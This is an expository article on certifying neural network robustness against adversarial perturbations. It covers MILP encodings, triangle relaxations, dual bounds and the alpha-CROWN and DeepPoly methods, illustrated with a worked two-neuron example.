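# Dual Bounds and Hybrid Exact-Relaxed Methods for Certifying Neural Network Robustness

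## The certification question and its exact and relaxed answers

Robustness certification is the part of neural network verification concerned with small changes to an input. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Attack programs search for adversarial examples, but failing to find one doesn't prove the network is robust, because the search may have missed it. Certification aims to prove robustness against every permitted change at once.

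Robustness is easier to specify formally than correctness. Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define formally when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Robustness requires that the label stay the same when the pixels change slightly, whatever the picture shows, and this condition can be stated exactly in mathematical terms.

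Two kinds of program try to prove that a network is robust. Exact verifiers settle every question given enough time, but that time can be exponential in the size of the network. Relaxed verifiers analyze a simpler, more permissive description of the network. They are fast but sometimes fail to prove robustness claims that are true. Hybrid verifiers use relaxed bounds where those suffice and exact methods for the rest. Many of the bounds that are quick to compute come from the dual of an optimization problem.

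### The worst-case margin

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function to every resulting number. The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(h) = max(0, h), where h is the neuron's pre-activation. A neuron is on and outputs h when h is positive, and is off and outputs zero when h is negative. The last layer produces one score per class, and the highest score determines the label.

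The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The allowed inputs usually form an l-infinity ball of radius ε around an input x, which contains every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 lets each pixel change independently by up to 0.1. The ball is convenient because two linear inequalities per coordinate describe it completely. However, it captures only a narrow kind of small change, and a certificate for it does not establish robustness to others, such as rotating a photograph.

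Certification then becomes the problem of minimizing the margin over the ball. If the minimum is positive for every rival class, the decision is robust. A ten-class classifier requires nine such minimizations per image.

A very small network is enough to try every method by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, which is a ball of radius 1 around the origin. Its two hidden neurons have the pre-activations

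a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂,

and its margin is

m = 4.5 − ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(b).

We can read this as a correct class with a constant score of 4.5 and a rival class with score ReLU(a) + 2 ReLU(b). The margin is 4.5 at the origin, and the question is whether it falls to zero anywhere in the square.

### Why the minimum is hard to find

In a convex minimization problem, every point on the line segment between two allowed points is also allowed, and every local minimum is a global one, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the true minimum. The graph of ReLU is not convex, because it contains the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2) but not their midpoint (0, 1), since ReLU(0) is 0. In the small network, both neurons are off at the input (−0.5, 0) and the margin is flat at 4.5, so a downhill search that starts there has no slope to follow.

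What rescues the exact approach is that the network becomes linear once the on/off state of each neuron is known. The lines a = 0 and b = 0 cut the square into four pieces, and on each piece the minimum is easy to find:

| Neuron a | Neuron b | Margin on this piece | Smallest value | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 4.5 − 3x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| on | off | 4.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 2.5 | (1, 1) |
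| off | on | 4.5 − 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| off | off | 4.5 | 4.5 | everywhere |

The exact worst case is therefore 0.5, and the network is robust.

Two neurons give four cases, and n neurons can give 2ⁿ. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so a table like the one above could need 2³⁰⁰ rows. The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method for linear programs and splits a neuron into cases only when it has to.

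They also stated that the verification problem is NP-complete, which implies that a fast general algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for many problems where decades of work have found none. The claim was correct, but the proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that a part of the construction meant to admit only inputs near 0 or 1 also admits everything in between. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. With that repair, an input can represent a true-or-false assignment to a logical formula, and the outputs equal their target values exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. The problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

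Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that shrinking the ball does not help either, because verification stays hard over any input set that contains an open set, however small. They take a graph with positive or negative edge weights and build a network with one input per node. The network outputs the sum over all edges of the weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ|, where two ReLUs compute each absolute value. If the inputs are 1 on one group of nodes and 0 on the others, the output is the total weight of the edges between the two groups. The output is positive somewhere exactly when some division of the nodes makes this total positive, and deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete. Certifying that the output never exceeds zero therefore requires showing that no division makes the total positive.

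A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces, and solving one linear program per piece gives the exact answer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) shows that this running time is essentially optimal in the worst case under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, cannot be solved in less than exponential time. Approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

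Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of roughly ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons. Their theorem applies to perturbations measured by the sum of the coordinate changes, so it does not carry over directly to the l-infinity ball. In l-infinity experiments on small digit classifiers, though, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found that the best radius from the relaxed verifiers they compared was less than half the true one.

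These theorems concern the worst case, so the problem can still be easy for some networks. Sälzer and Lange also showed that it takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. A neuron that stays on or stays off over the whole ball is linear there, so the difficulty depends on how many neurons can switch.

### Intervals and the exact encoding

Finding out which neurons can switch requires pre-activation bounds: a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the value entering each ReLU. Interval arithmetic is the cheapest way to get them. It passes the range of every quantity forward through the network, treating the quantities as if they varied independently. In the small network a and b both range over [−2, 2], so each ReLU output lies in [0, 2], and the margin is at least

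4.5 − 2 − 2·2 = −1.5.

The ranges for a and b are exact, as they are for the first layer of any network, because the coordinates of the ball vary independently. The bound becomes inexact one step later. A margin of −1.5 would need a = 2 and b = 2 at the same input, but a reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and b only at (1, −1).

With l and u in hand, most neurons of a typical network may need no further thought. If u ≤ 0 the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0 it always equals h. The remaining neurons, with l < 0 < u, are the unstable ones. Many exact verifiers pass them to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation h and output y, Tjeng and colleagues use one variable z, restricted to 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

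- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ h
- y ≤ u·z
- y ≤ h − l·(1 − z)

When z = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0, this gives y = 0, and y ≥ h then requires h ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ h − l, which excludes nothing because h is never below l. When z = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ h. Together with y ≥ h, this gives y = h, and y ≥ 0 then requires h ≥ 0. The third becomes y ≤ u, which excludes nothing. The four inequalities and the binary variable therefore reproduce ReLU exactly. For the small network, the solver has two binary variables to decide, and it returns 0.5.

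### From fractions to the triangle

The binary variable is the expensive part. If z may take any value between 0 and 1, the whole problem turns into an ordinary linear program, which a solver can finish in polynomial time. The price is easy to work out. For a given h, the output y can now rise as far as the smaller of u·z and h − l·(1 − z). The former grows with z and the latter shrinks, because l is negative, so the ceiling is highest where they meet, at z = (h − l)/(u − l). There

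y ≤ u·(h − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ h, it encloses a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU between its bounds. Ehlers (2017) used this triangle relaxation to speed up an exact search in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) describe the relaxation's equivalence with the fractional MILP as folklore and write out the proof.

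For the small network l = −2 and u = 2 at both neurons, so the top edges are a/2 + 1 and b/2 + 1. The margin falls as the outputs rise, which means the worst case sits on those edges:

m ≥ 4.5 − (a/2 + 1) − 2·(b/2 + 1) = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The relaxed minimum over the square is −0.5, at (1, −1). The true outputs of neurons a and b at that input are 0 and 2. The relaxation gives the correct output for b but gives 1 for a, because it allows the midpoint (0, 1) described earlier, which corresponds to z = ½. This error of 1 in a's output accounts for the whole difference between −0.5 and the true worst case of 0.5.

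Both the MILP and the triangle contain the bounds l and u as constants. If the bounds are wrong, the inequalities exclude values the network can actually produce, and the proof is invalid. If the bounds are correct but loose, both formulations remain valid, but the triangle grows, since its height at h = 0 is −l·u/(u − l). Widening the bounds from [−2, 2] to [−4, 4] doubles this height to 2 and lowers the relaxed worst case of the small network from −0.5 to −3.5, well below the bound from plain intervals.

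The exact answer would still be 0.5, but loose bounds slow a MILP solver, which works by repeatedly solving fractional versions of the problem. Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on a digit classifier at radius 0.1. The main solve took 0.08 seconds on average with bounds computed for the ball around each image, and 56 seconds with bounds computed for all valid images. Tight bounds also show more neurons to be stable. Of two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs, one had about 121 possibly unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the other had about 546 and took 136 seconds.

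### A failed proof and a counterexample

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Interval bounds, the triangle relaxation and the MILP all give sound verifiers, provided the arithmetic is right. An exact verifier is also complete, meaning that given enough time it either proves the property or produces a counterexample. The two relaxations are incomplete. Both fail on the small network, which is robust by a margin of 0.5, because their lower bounds of −1.5 and −0.5 are negative.

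Neither negative number is evidence against the network; each means only that a proof attempt failed. A counterexample is an input in the ball at which the network itself has a margin of zero or less, which anyone can check by running the network. The triangle relaxation produces a candidate, (1, −1), but the network's margin there is 0.5. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) notes that a detector built on the relaxation catches every adversarial example within the chosen radius but may also flag harmless inputs.

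A verifier can prove that an input is robust, refute it, or leave it undecided. Exact verifiers also leave some inputs undecided in practice, because people run them with a time limit. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and proved robust, so every undecided input counts as a failure. For one digit classifier at radius 0.1, a standard attack found errors on 4.11% of test images, including those misclassified without any perturbation. An earlier relaxed bound guaranteed only that the true error rate was at most 5.82%. The MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues decided every image and found the rate to be 4.38%.

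That network had been trained with a relaxed bound in mind, which keeps the undecided band thin. The band can be very wide on a verification-agnostic network, one not trained to be easy to verify. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on branch and bound (an exact search that splits the problem into cases), on a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, allowing up to 2,000 seconds per image. It proved 40% of the images robust. Another 10% were misclassified or successfully attacked, and the remaining half were undecided.

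### Weak duality

A relaxed verifier can obtain a valid bound without solving its linear program. Every linear minimization problem has a dual, a maximization problem whose variables, called multipliers, assign a non-negative weight to each inequality. If adding the weighted inequalities to the objective cancels the original variables, the constant that remains is a lower bound on the objective. By weak duality, this holds for every admissible choice of weights, even a poor one. A dual bound therefore never exceeds the minimum of the relaxed problem, which in turn never exceeds the true worst-case margin.

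The calculation that gave −0.5 was already of this kind. It used weight 1 on the top edge of neuron a's triangle, weight 2 on that of neuron b, weight 1.5 on x₁ ≤ 1 and weight 0.5 on x₂ ≥ −1. Suppose someone chooses badly and puts weight 2 on both top edges, which requires weight 1 on the constraint that neuron a's output is at least 0. The bound becomes

4.5 − (a + 2) − (b + 2) = 0.5 − 2x₁ ≥ −1.5.

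Stopping the dual optimization early gives a looser lower bound on the margin, but the bound is still correct. The multipliers can therefore come from a rough optimization or a fixed formula. Wong and Kolter use a formula that can be evaluated with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. Stopping the original minimization early does not give a valid lower bound, because the solver has only found the margin at some point, and other points may have lower margins.

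Weak duality also means that no multipliers for this linear program can give a bound above −0.5, the program's minimum. Certifying the small network therefore requires either a tighter relaxation of its neurons or a split into cases.

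## The dual linear program as a backward pass

Choosing multipliers by inspection works for two neurons but not for thousands. Wong and Kolter instead use a backward pass, which they derive from the dual of the triangle-relaxed problem for a ReLU network of any depth. They noticed that the constraints of this dual have the form of a neural network running from the output back to the input, which they call the dual network.

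### Deriving the recursion

The network has layers 1 to k, where layer 1 is the perturbed input, y₁ = x′. Each later layer has pre-activations hᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢyᵢ + dᵢ, where Wᵢ holds the weights and dᵢ the biases, and each hidden layer has outputs yᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ). The margin is cᵀhₖ, where the vector c has a 1 for the correct class, a −1 for the rival class and zeros elsewhere. The relaxed problem minimizes cᵀhₖ subject to the layer equations and the limits of the ball around x, with a triangle relaxation replacing the ReLU at each unstable neuron.

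The dual assigns weights to these constraints so that the variables cancel. A layer equation can take a weight of either sign, and the vector νᵢ₊₁ holds the weights for the equations that define hᵢ₊₁. The three edges of a triangle take non-negative weights:

- μ for y ≥ 0
- τ for y ≥ h
- λ for the top edge, in the form (u − l)·y ≤ u·h − u·l

In the weighted sum, the output y of an unstable neuron cancels when

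(u − l)·λ − μ − τ = ν̂,

and its pre-activation h cancels when

ν = u·λ − τ.

Here ν is the neuron's entry in νᵢ, and ν̂ is its entry in Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁, which depends only on the layers closer to the output. Given ν̂, we can choose λ, μ and τ to satisfy the equation for y, compute ν from the equation for h, and move one layer closer to the input.

When h lies strictly between l and u, the output cannot be on the top edge of the triangle and a lower edge at once, so Wong and Kolter give weight to either the top edge or the lower edges. If ν̂ is positive, all the weight goes to the top edge, so λ = ν̂/(u − l) and ν = ν̂·u/(u − l). If ν̂ is negative, the two lower edges share a total weight of |ν̂|, which can be split between them freely. If α is the share given to y ≥ h, then ν = α·ν̂.

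The recursion starts from νₖ = −c. At each layer it computes ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁ and then applies one of these rules to every neuron:

| Neuron | ν if ν̂ ≥ 0 | ν if ν̂ < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| always off | 0 | 0 |
| always on | ν̂ | ν̂ |
| unstable | ν̂·u/(u − l) | α·ν̂, for any α from 0 to 1 |

Backpropagation, which computes gradients for training, multiplies by the same transposed matrices as the dual network. At each ReLU, it passes the signal through if the neuron is on and blocks it if the neuron is off. The dual network differs only at unstable neurons, where it passes through a fraction of the signal. A pass of this kind takes about as long as a gradient pass, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier.

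At the input, the constants that remain in the weighted sum add up to the dual bound:

J = −Σ νᵢ₊₁ᵀdᵢ − xᵀν̂₁ − ε·‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ l·max(ν, 0).

The first sum collects the biases across the layers. The next term depends on the center of the ball. The term with ε accounts for the worst perturbation, in which every coordinate moves by ε in the harmful direction. Here ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in ν̂₁. For a ball with a different shape, only this norm changes.

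The last sum, over the unstable neurons, is the amount the relaxation subtracts from the bound. For a neuron with positive ν̂, the term l·ν equals −ν̂ times the height of its triangle at h = 0, which is −l·u/(u − l). A neuron therefore lowers the bound more when its triangle is taller and when the margin depends on it more strongly.

### The pass on the small network

The small network has the margin as its only output, so c is 1 and the recursion starts from −1. The output layer gives weight −1 to neuron a and −2 to neuron b, so ν̂ = (1, 2). A positive entry means that a larger output lowers the margin. Both neurons range over [−2, 2], which makes u/(u − l) equal to 0.5 and ν = (0.5, 1). Since a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, the last step gives

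ν̂₁ = (0.5 + 1, 0.5 − 1) = (1.5, −0.5).

The output bias contributes 4.5. The ball has its center at the origin, so the term in x vanishes, and its radius of 1 costs 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The two triangles cost 2·0.5 + 2·1 = 3. Hence

J = 4.5 − 2 − 3 = −0.5.

This is the optimum of the linear program, so one backward pass found the same value a solver would. The pass did not involve α because both entries of ν̂ at the hidden layer were positive.

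### What the slopes do

The slope matters where a larger output y would raise the margin. The worst case then has a low output, so the bound depends on the lower edges of the triangle, y ≥ h and y ≥ 0. Weighting these inequalities by α and 1 − α and adding them gives y ≥ α·h, whose boundary is a line of slope α through the origin. For α from 0 to 1, this line is at or below h when h is positive and at or below 0 when h is negative. It therefore never rises above the ReLU, and every such α gives a valid bound.

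Expressions that combine a ReLU with a linear term, such as ReLU(a) − a/2, arise whenever an unstable neuron sits beside one that is always on. For a between −2 and 2, the true minimum of this expression is 0, at a = 0. Replacing ReLU(a) with α·a gives (α − 0.5)·a, whose minimum over the range is −2·|α − 0.5|. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give −1, while a slope of 0.5 gives the true minimum.

For ReLU(a) without the linear term, the minimum is again 0, but now a slope of 0 gives that value and a slope of 0.5 gives −1. The two expressions contain the same neuron with the same bounds but need different slopes, so a rule based only on l and u cannot always choose the best slope.

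Wong and Kolter nevertheless use such a rule and set α = u/(u − l) at every unstable neuron, mainly because it simplifies the computation. With this slope, an unstable neuron multiplies ν̂ by the same factor whatever the sign of ν̂, so the whole backward pass becomes a product of matrices. They also argue from the conjugate function of the triangle that u/(u − l) is the largest slope that adds no extra term to the bound. This justification is weaker because it doesn't single out u/(u − l). For negative ν̂, the neuron's own term in the bound is |ν̂| times the largest value of α·h − y on the triangle, which is 0 for every α between 0 and 1.

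### Bounds for the inner layers

The recursion needs l and u for every hidden neuron. In the first hidden layer, these follow exactly from the ball. In deeper layers, J can supply them because it can bound any linear function of any layer. Using a neuron's pre-activation in place of the margin gives its lower bound, and doing the same with the negative of the pre-activation, then flipping the sign of the result, gives its upper bound. Wong and Kolter compute these bounds layer by layer. The bounds on layer 2 determine the triangles there, those triangles give bounds on layer 3, and so on up to the output.

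One more layer on the small network shows the procedure. Let a third hidden neuron take m as its pre-activation, and let the new margin be

r = 4.6 − ReLU(m).

The true range of m is 0.5 to 4.5, so the new margin never falls below 0.1 and the extended network is robust. A verifier first has to compute a range for m. The pass above gives the lower limit, −0.5. For the upper limit, the pass runs on −m. This makes ν̂ = (−1, −2), so the slopes affect the bound. With α = 0.5, the pass continues with (−0.5, −1) and (−1.5, 0.5), which gives J = −4.5 − 2 = −6.5, so m ≤ 6.5. With α = 0, it gives m ≤ 4.5, which is exact.

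Plain intervals also give 4.5, since they use the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. At this neuron, the fixed slope therefore does worse than the method that takes the least computation. Over several layers, though, intervals can be much looser than the fixed slope because their slack multiplies from layer to layer. On a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and a radius of 0.05, Wong and Kolter found that one output actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. The triangle relaxation came close to that range, while layer-by-layer intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47.

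Most of the computation goes into the inner bounds. A digit classifier has only nine margins per image, but each of the two classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues compared has 4,804 pre-activations, all of which need a lower and an upper limit. Because the slope is fixed, the pass is linear and reversing the sign of c reverses every ν, so one set of matrix products gives both limits for a whole layer. Even so, the algorithm must carry one vector through the network for every input coordinate, or 784 for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. It must also carry one for every unstable neuron, from that neuron's layer onward, because the relaxation term l·max(ν, 0) is not linear and needs each ν separately. Wong and Kolter called this the worst-scaling part of their method and considered it infeasible for photographs the size of those in ImageNet.

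Bounding layer i takes a pass through all the layers before it, so the total time grows with the square of the number of layers (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*).

Some methods reduce this computation by accepting looser inner bounds. CROWN-IBP, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), uses intervals for all the inner layers, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and runs the backward pass only for the output. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes a relaxed variant whose time and memory grow linearly with the size of the network. These savings matter most when training against J, because training repeats the computation for every batch of images.

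### The same bounds without duality

Two widely used verifiers use the same recursion, but neither was derived from a dual problem. CROWN (2018) starts with the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output that has a negative coefficient with its upper line, and each output that has a positive coefficient with a lower line of slope α. The result is a linear function of that layer's pre-activations, and therefore of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating this step gives a linear function of the input, whose minimum over the ball has a closed form.

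In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) built DeepPoly with abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single ones. Their abstract domain combines polyhedra with intervals and has rules for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling layers.

For the small network, substitution gives the linear bound already found from the top edges of the triangles:

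m ≥ 1.5 − 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The coefficients are the entries of ν̂₁ with their signs reversed, and the constant is 4.5 minus the 3 that comes from the triangles. The agreement holds in general because each line that CROWN substitutes is an edge of the triangle or a weighted mixture of its two lower edges, and the weights are admissible values of λ, μ and τ. CROWN and DeepPoly therefore compute dual bounds for the triangle-relaxed linear program.

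Salman and colleagues worked out this correspondence and showed that one backward formula reproduces several published methods, depending on the slope α. Setting α = u/(u − l) gives both Wong and Kolter's bound and Fast-Lin, the method in Weng and colleagues' work on certified radii. The same formula gives CROWN when it uses CROWN's choice of slopes. Salman and colleagues also note that DeepPoly and CROWN return numerically identical bounds, although their implementations differ and DeepPoly's handles rounding more carefully.

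CROWN and DeepPoly choose each slope to keep the lower line close to the ReLU. The area between the two is

α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2.

This is linear in α, so its minimum is at an end of the range, with slope 1 when u is larger than −l and slope 0 when it is smaller. Salman and colleagues report that this adaptive choice verifies more than the fixed slope. It is still a heuristic based only on l and u. For ReLU(a) − a/2 over [−2, 2], where the two areas are equal, either choice gives a lower bound of −1, while Wong and Kolter's slope gives the exact minimum of 0.

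### Optimizing the slopes

Any slope α in [0, 1] gives a valid bound, so a program can search for slopes that give a tighter one. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method now known as α-CROWN, which treats each α as a variable and improves it by gradient ascent on the bound. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the steps. The method starts from CROWN's slopes, moves each one in the direction that tightens the bound, and resets any value that leaves [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. After a set number of rounds, it finishes with an ordinary CROWN pass.

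On ReLU(a) − a/2, the bound −2·|α − 0.5| rises at rate 2 as α increases from 0. With a step size of 0.1, α goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the bound goes from −1 to −0.6, −0.2 and −0.2. α then alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 until the step size shrinks. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), each step of the search requires one full backward pass, and DeepPoly is the special case of zero steps.

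If the inner bounds stay fixed, the best slopes give a bound exactly equal to the optimum of the linear program. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general form of this result that includes multipliers for case splits. Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes, but it runs on graphics processors, and Xu and colleagues report that it is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the linear program.

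They also found that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than that linear program. This doesn't violate weak duality, because the slopes also affect the inner bounds l and u, and when those tighten, the triangles shrink and the linear program changes. A linear-programming solver has to treat l and u as constants, since making them variables would destroy linearity.

The extended network shows the effect. Its new margin is r = 4.6 − ReLU(m), and the bound depends both on the range for m and on the slopes at neurons a and b in the final pass:

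| Range for m | Slopes in the final pass | Lower bound on r |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 6.5 | 0.5 | −1.90 |
| −0.5 to 6.5 | 0 | −0.04 |
| −0.5 to 4.5 | 0 | 0.10 |

The value −0.04 is the optimum of the linear program built on the looser range, so even a perfect solver would fail to certify the network. Using better slopes in the earlier computation of m's upper limit lowers that limit to 4.5, which is enough to certify the network. Salman and colleagues test the same three levels of effort. LP-GREEDY uses slopes from a formula throughout, LP-LAST solves the linear program exactly for the last layer only, and LP-ALL solves it exactly for every neuron in turn.

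In a 200-step experiment, Xu and colleagues saw the same order. A linear program built on inner bounds from heuristic slopes was much tighter than the unoptimized backward pass, but the optimized pass soon became tighter still. A linear program built on the optimized inner bounds was slightly tighter again. So α-CROWN beats a linear program with poor inner bounds but cannot beat LP-ALL, because each inner bound it computes is a dual bound on a linear program of the same kind.

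Optimizing every slope independently takes a lot of computation. Each inner neuron can have its own slopes for every unstable neuron before it, with separate sets for its lower and upper bounds. A network with three hidden layers of 100 unstable neurons would need 60,000 slopes for the inner bounds alone. Wang and colleagues let all the neurons in a layer share one set, which reduces the number to 600. The joint problem is not convex, so the search may settle on a poor solution, but the bound stays valid. The approach is still in use. The entry for α,β-CROWN in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes optimizing inner and final bounds jointly by gradient ascent.

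### What loose inner bounds still cost

Adjusting slopes cannot tighten every inner bound. The lower limit of −0.5 on m came only from top edges, whose slopes are fixed. The true value of m never falls below 0.5, so the third neuron is always on, but the verifier has to treat it as unstable. If a later layer computes ReLU(m) − m, the true result is always 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.5. With the interval limit of −1.5 for m, the relaxation would allow up to 1.25, and no choice of multipliers in the final pass would lower that figure. A gap in an early layer thus widens the gaps after it. Salman and colleagues name this compounding as one source of looseness and expect it to cause the most trouble in very deep or recurrent networks.

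*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional loss, which comes from lines that fit the ReLUs poorly over the assumed set of pre-activations, from geometric loss, which comes from assuming too large a set. With the best slopes, α-CROWN has no functional loss at a layer. It still has geometric loss, even when the limits for each neuron are perfect, because separate limits only confine the pre-activations to a box.

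In the small network, the box is the square where a and b each range over [−2, 2]. The inputs can only produce pairs in the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2, which has half the square's area. The margin is at least 0.5 on the diamond, so the constant 0.5 is a valid linear lower bound there. But the margin formula gives −1.5 at the square's corner a = b = 2, so 0.5 is not a valid bound on the whole square. The limits −2 and 2 are already exact, so they cannot be tightened to fix this.

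The mismatch is larger when the perturbations fill a Euclidean ball instead of a cube. Chiu and colleagues note that the corners of the box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far in 784 dimensions. This looseness affects every method that relaxes each neuron separately over such a box, however good its multipliers are.

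## Training networks against a dual bound

A dual bound usually certifies very little on a normally trained network. Wong and Kolter trained such a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and applied their bound at radius 0.1. The network misclassified 1.07% of unaltered test images, but the bound could not guarantee an error rate below 100% under attack. Much of this gap reflected real vulnerability, since projected gradient descent, a standard attack, raised the error to 81.68%. Training against the bound makes the network more robust and its robustness easier to prove.

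### From a margin bound to a loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy. In terms of the margins mᵢ over the rival classes i, the cross-entropy of one image is

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)).

The loss falls whenever a margin rises. Every input x′ in the ball satisfies mᵢ(x′) ≥ Jᵢ, where Jᵢ is the dual bound for rival i, so

L(x′) ≤ ln(1 + Σ exp(−Jᵢ)).

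The right-hand side doesn't depend on x′, so it bounds the loss at every input in the ball, including any that a future attack with full knowledge of the network might find. Wong and Kolter call this bound the robust loss. They prove the inequality for any loss that is monotonic in the margins and doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same constant.

In the small network, the loss is 0.01 at the origin and 0.47 at the true worst case, where the margin is 0.5. The dual bound of −0.5 gives a robust loss of 0.97. Several rival classes add further slack, because each Jᵢ may correspond to a different worst input, while an attacker has to choose one.

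Matrix products, absolute values and maxima make up J, so ordinary training software can compute its gradient with respect to the weights. The gradient also passes through the inner bounds l and u, which depend on the weights too. To see what a training step does, let the output weights of the small network vary:

m = 4.5 − p·ReLU(a) − q·ReLU(b), starting from p = 1 and q = 2.

As long as q ≥ p ≥ 0, the worst case and its two lower bounds are

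- exact worst case: 4.5 − 2q
- dual bound J: 4.5 − p − 2q
- interval bound: 4.5 − 2p − 2q

Gradient ascent on J lowers p at rate 1 and q at rate 2. A step of size 0.2 gives p = 0.8 and q = 1.6, which raises J from −0.5 to 0.5 and certifies the network. The true worst case rises from 0.5 to 1.3. The gap between J and the true worst case equals p, so it shrinks from 1 to 0.8.

Training against a bound also restricts the network more than robustness alone requires. In the example, reducing p does not improve the true worst case, but the dual bound still penalizes p, and the interval bound penalizes it twice as strongly.

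Adversarial training, the main alternative, trains the network on perturbed images that an attack program finds. This minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since a better attack might raise the loss further. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, argue that minimizing a lower bound can lead the optimizer to favor weights whose loss is understated because the attack fails. An upper bound overstates the loss of weights for which it is loose, so the optimizer tends to avoid them.

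A low robust loss on the training images doesn't guarantee robustness on new ones, so certifying a new image requires computing the bound for that image. In deployment the true label is unknown, so the computation uses the predicted label instead. A positive result then proves that the network assigns the same label to every input within the ball, although that label may be wrong.

### The first results and their cost

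Wong and Kolter trained a network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers on MNIST at radius 0.1. Its ordinary error was 1.80%, and they used J to prove that its error under any attack within the ball was at most 5.82%. Tjeng and colleagues later found that the exact worst-case error was 4.38%.

The method performed much worse on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, even at the smaller radius of 0.01. Ordinary error was 20.38%, against 16.01% for a normally trained network. Error under the attack was 33.74%, and the bound was 40.67% in the paper's results table but 42.09% in its text.

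Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training. Computing the inner bounds took most of this time.

### A semidefinite dual for two layers

At about the same time, Raghunathan and colleagues developed a different dual defence for networks with a single hidden layer. In their bound, moving from x to x′ can lower the margin by at most ε times the largest l1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of the margin's gradient anywhere in the ball. If W holds the hidden weights and v the output weights, the gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s, where s lists the slope of each activation function. The method allows every slope to be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the input. The largest norm is then the maximum of tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s, where the entries of t lie between −1 and 1 and supply the signs.

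For the small network, the largest possible drop from the margin of 4.5 at the origin is the maximum of

t₁(s₁ + 2s₂) + t₂(s₁ − 2s₂).

The maximum is 4, so the margin is at least 0.5, and this bound is exact. For larger networks, however, the maximization resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups to maximize the total edge weight between them. Raghunathan and colleagues relax it as is standard for MAXCUT, replacing each product of two variables with an entry of a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and whose diagonal entries are at most 1. The result is a semidefinite program (SDP), and any choice of multipliers for its dual again gives a valid bound.

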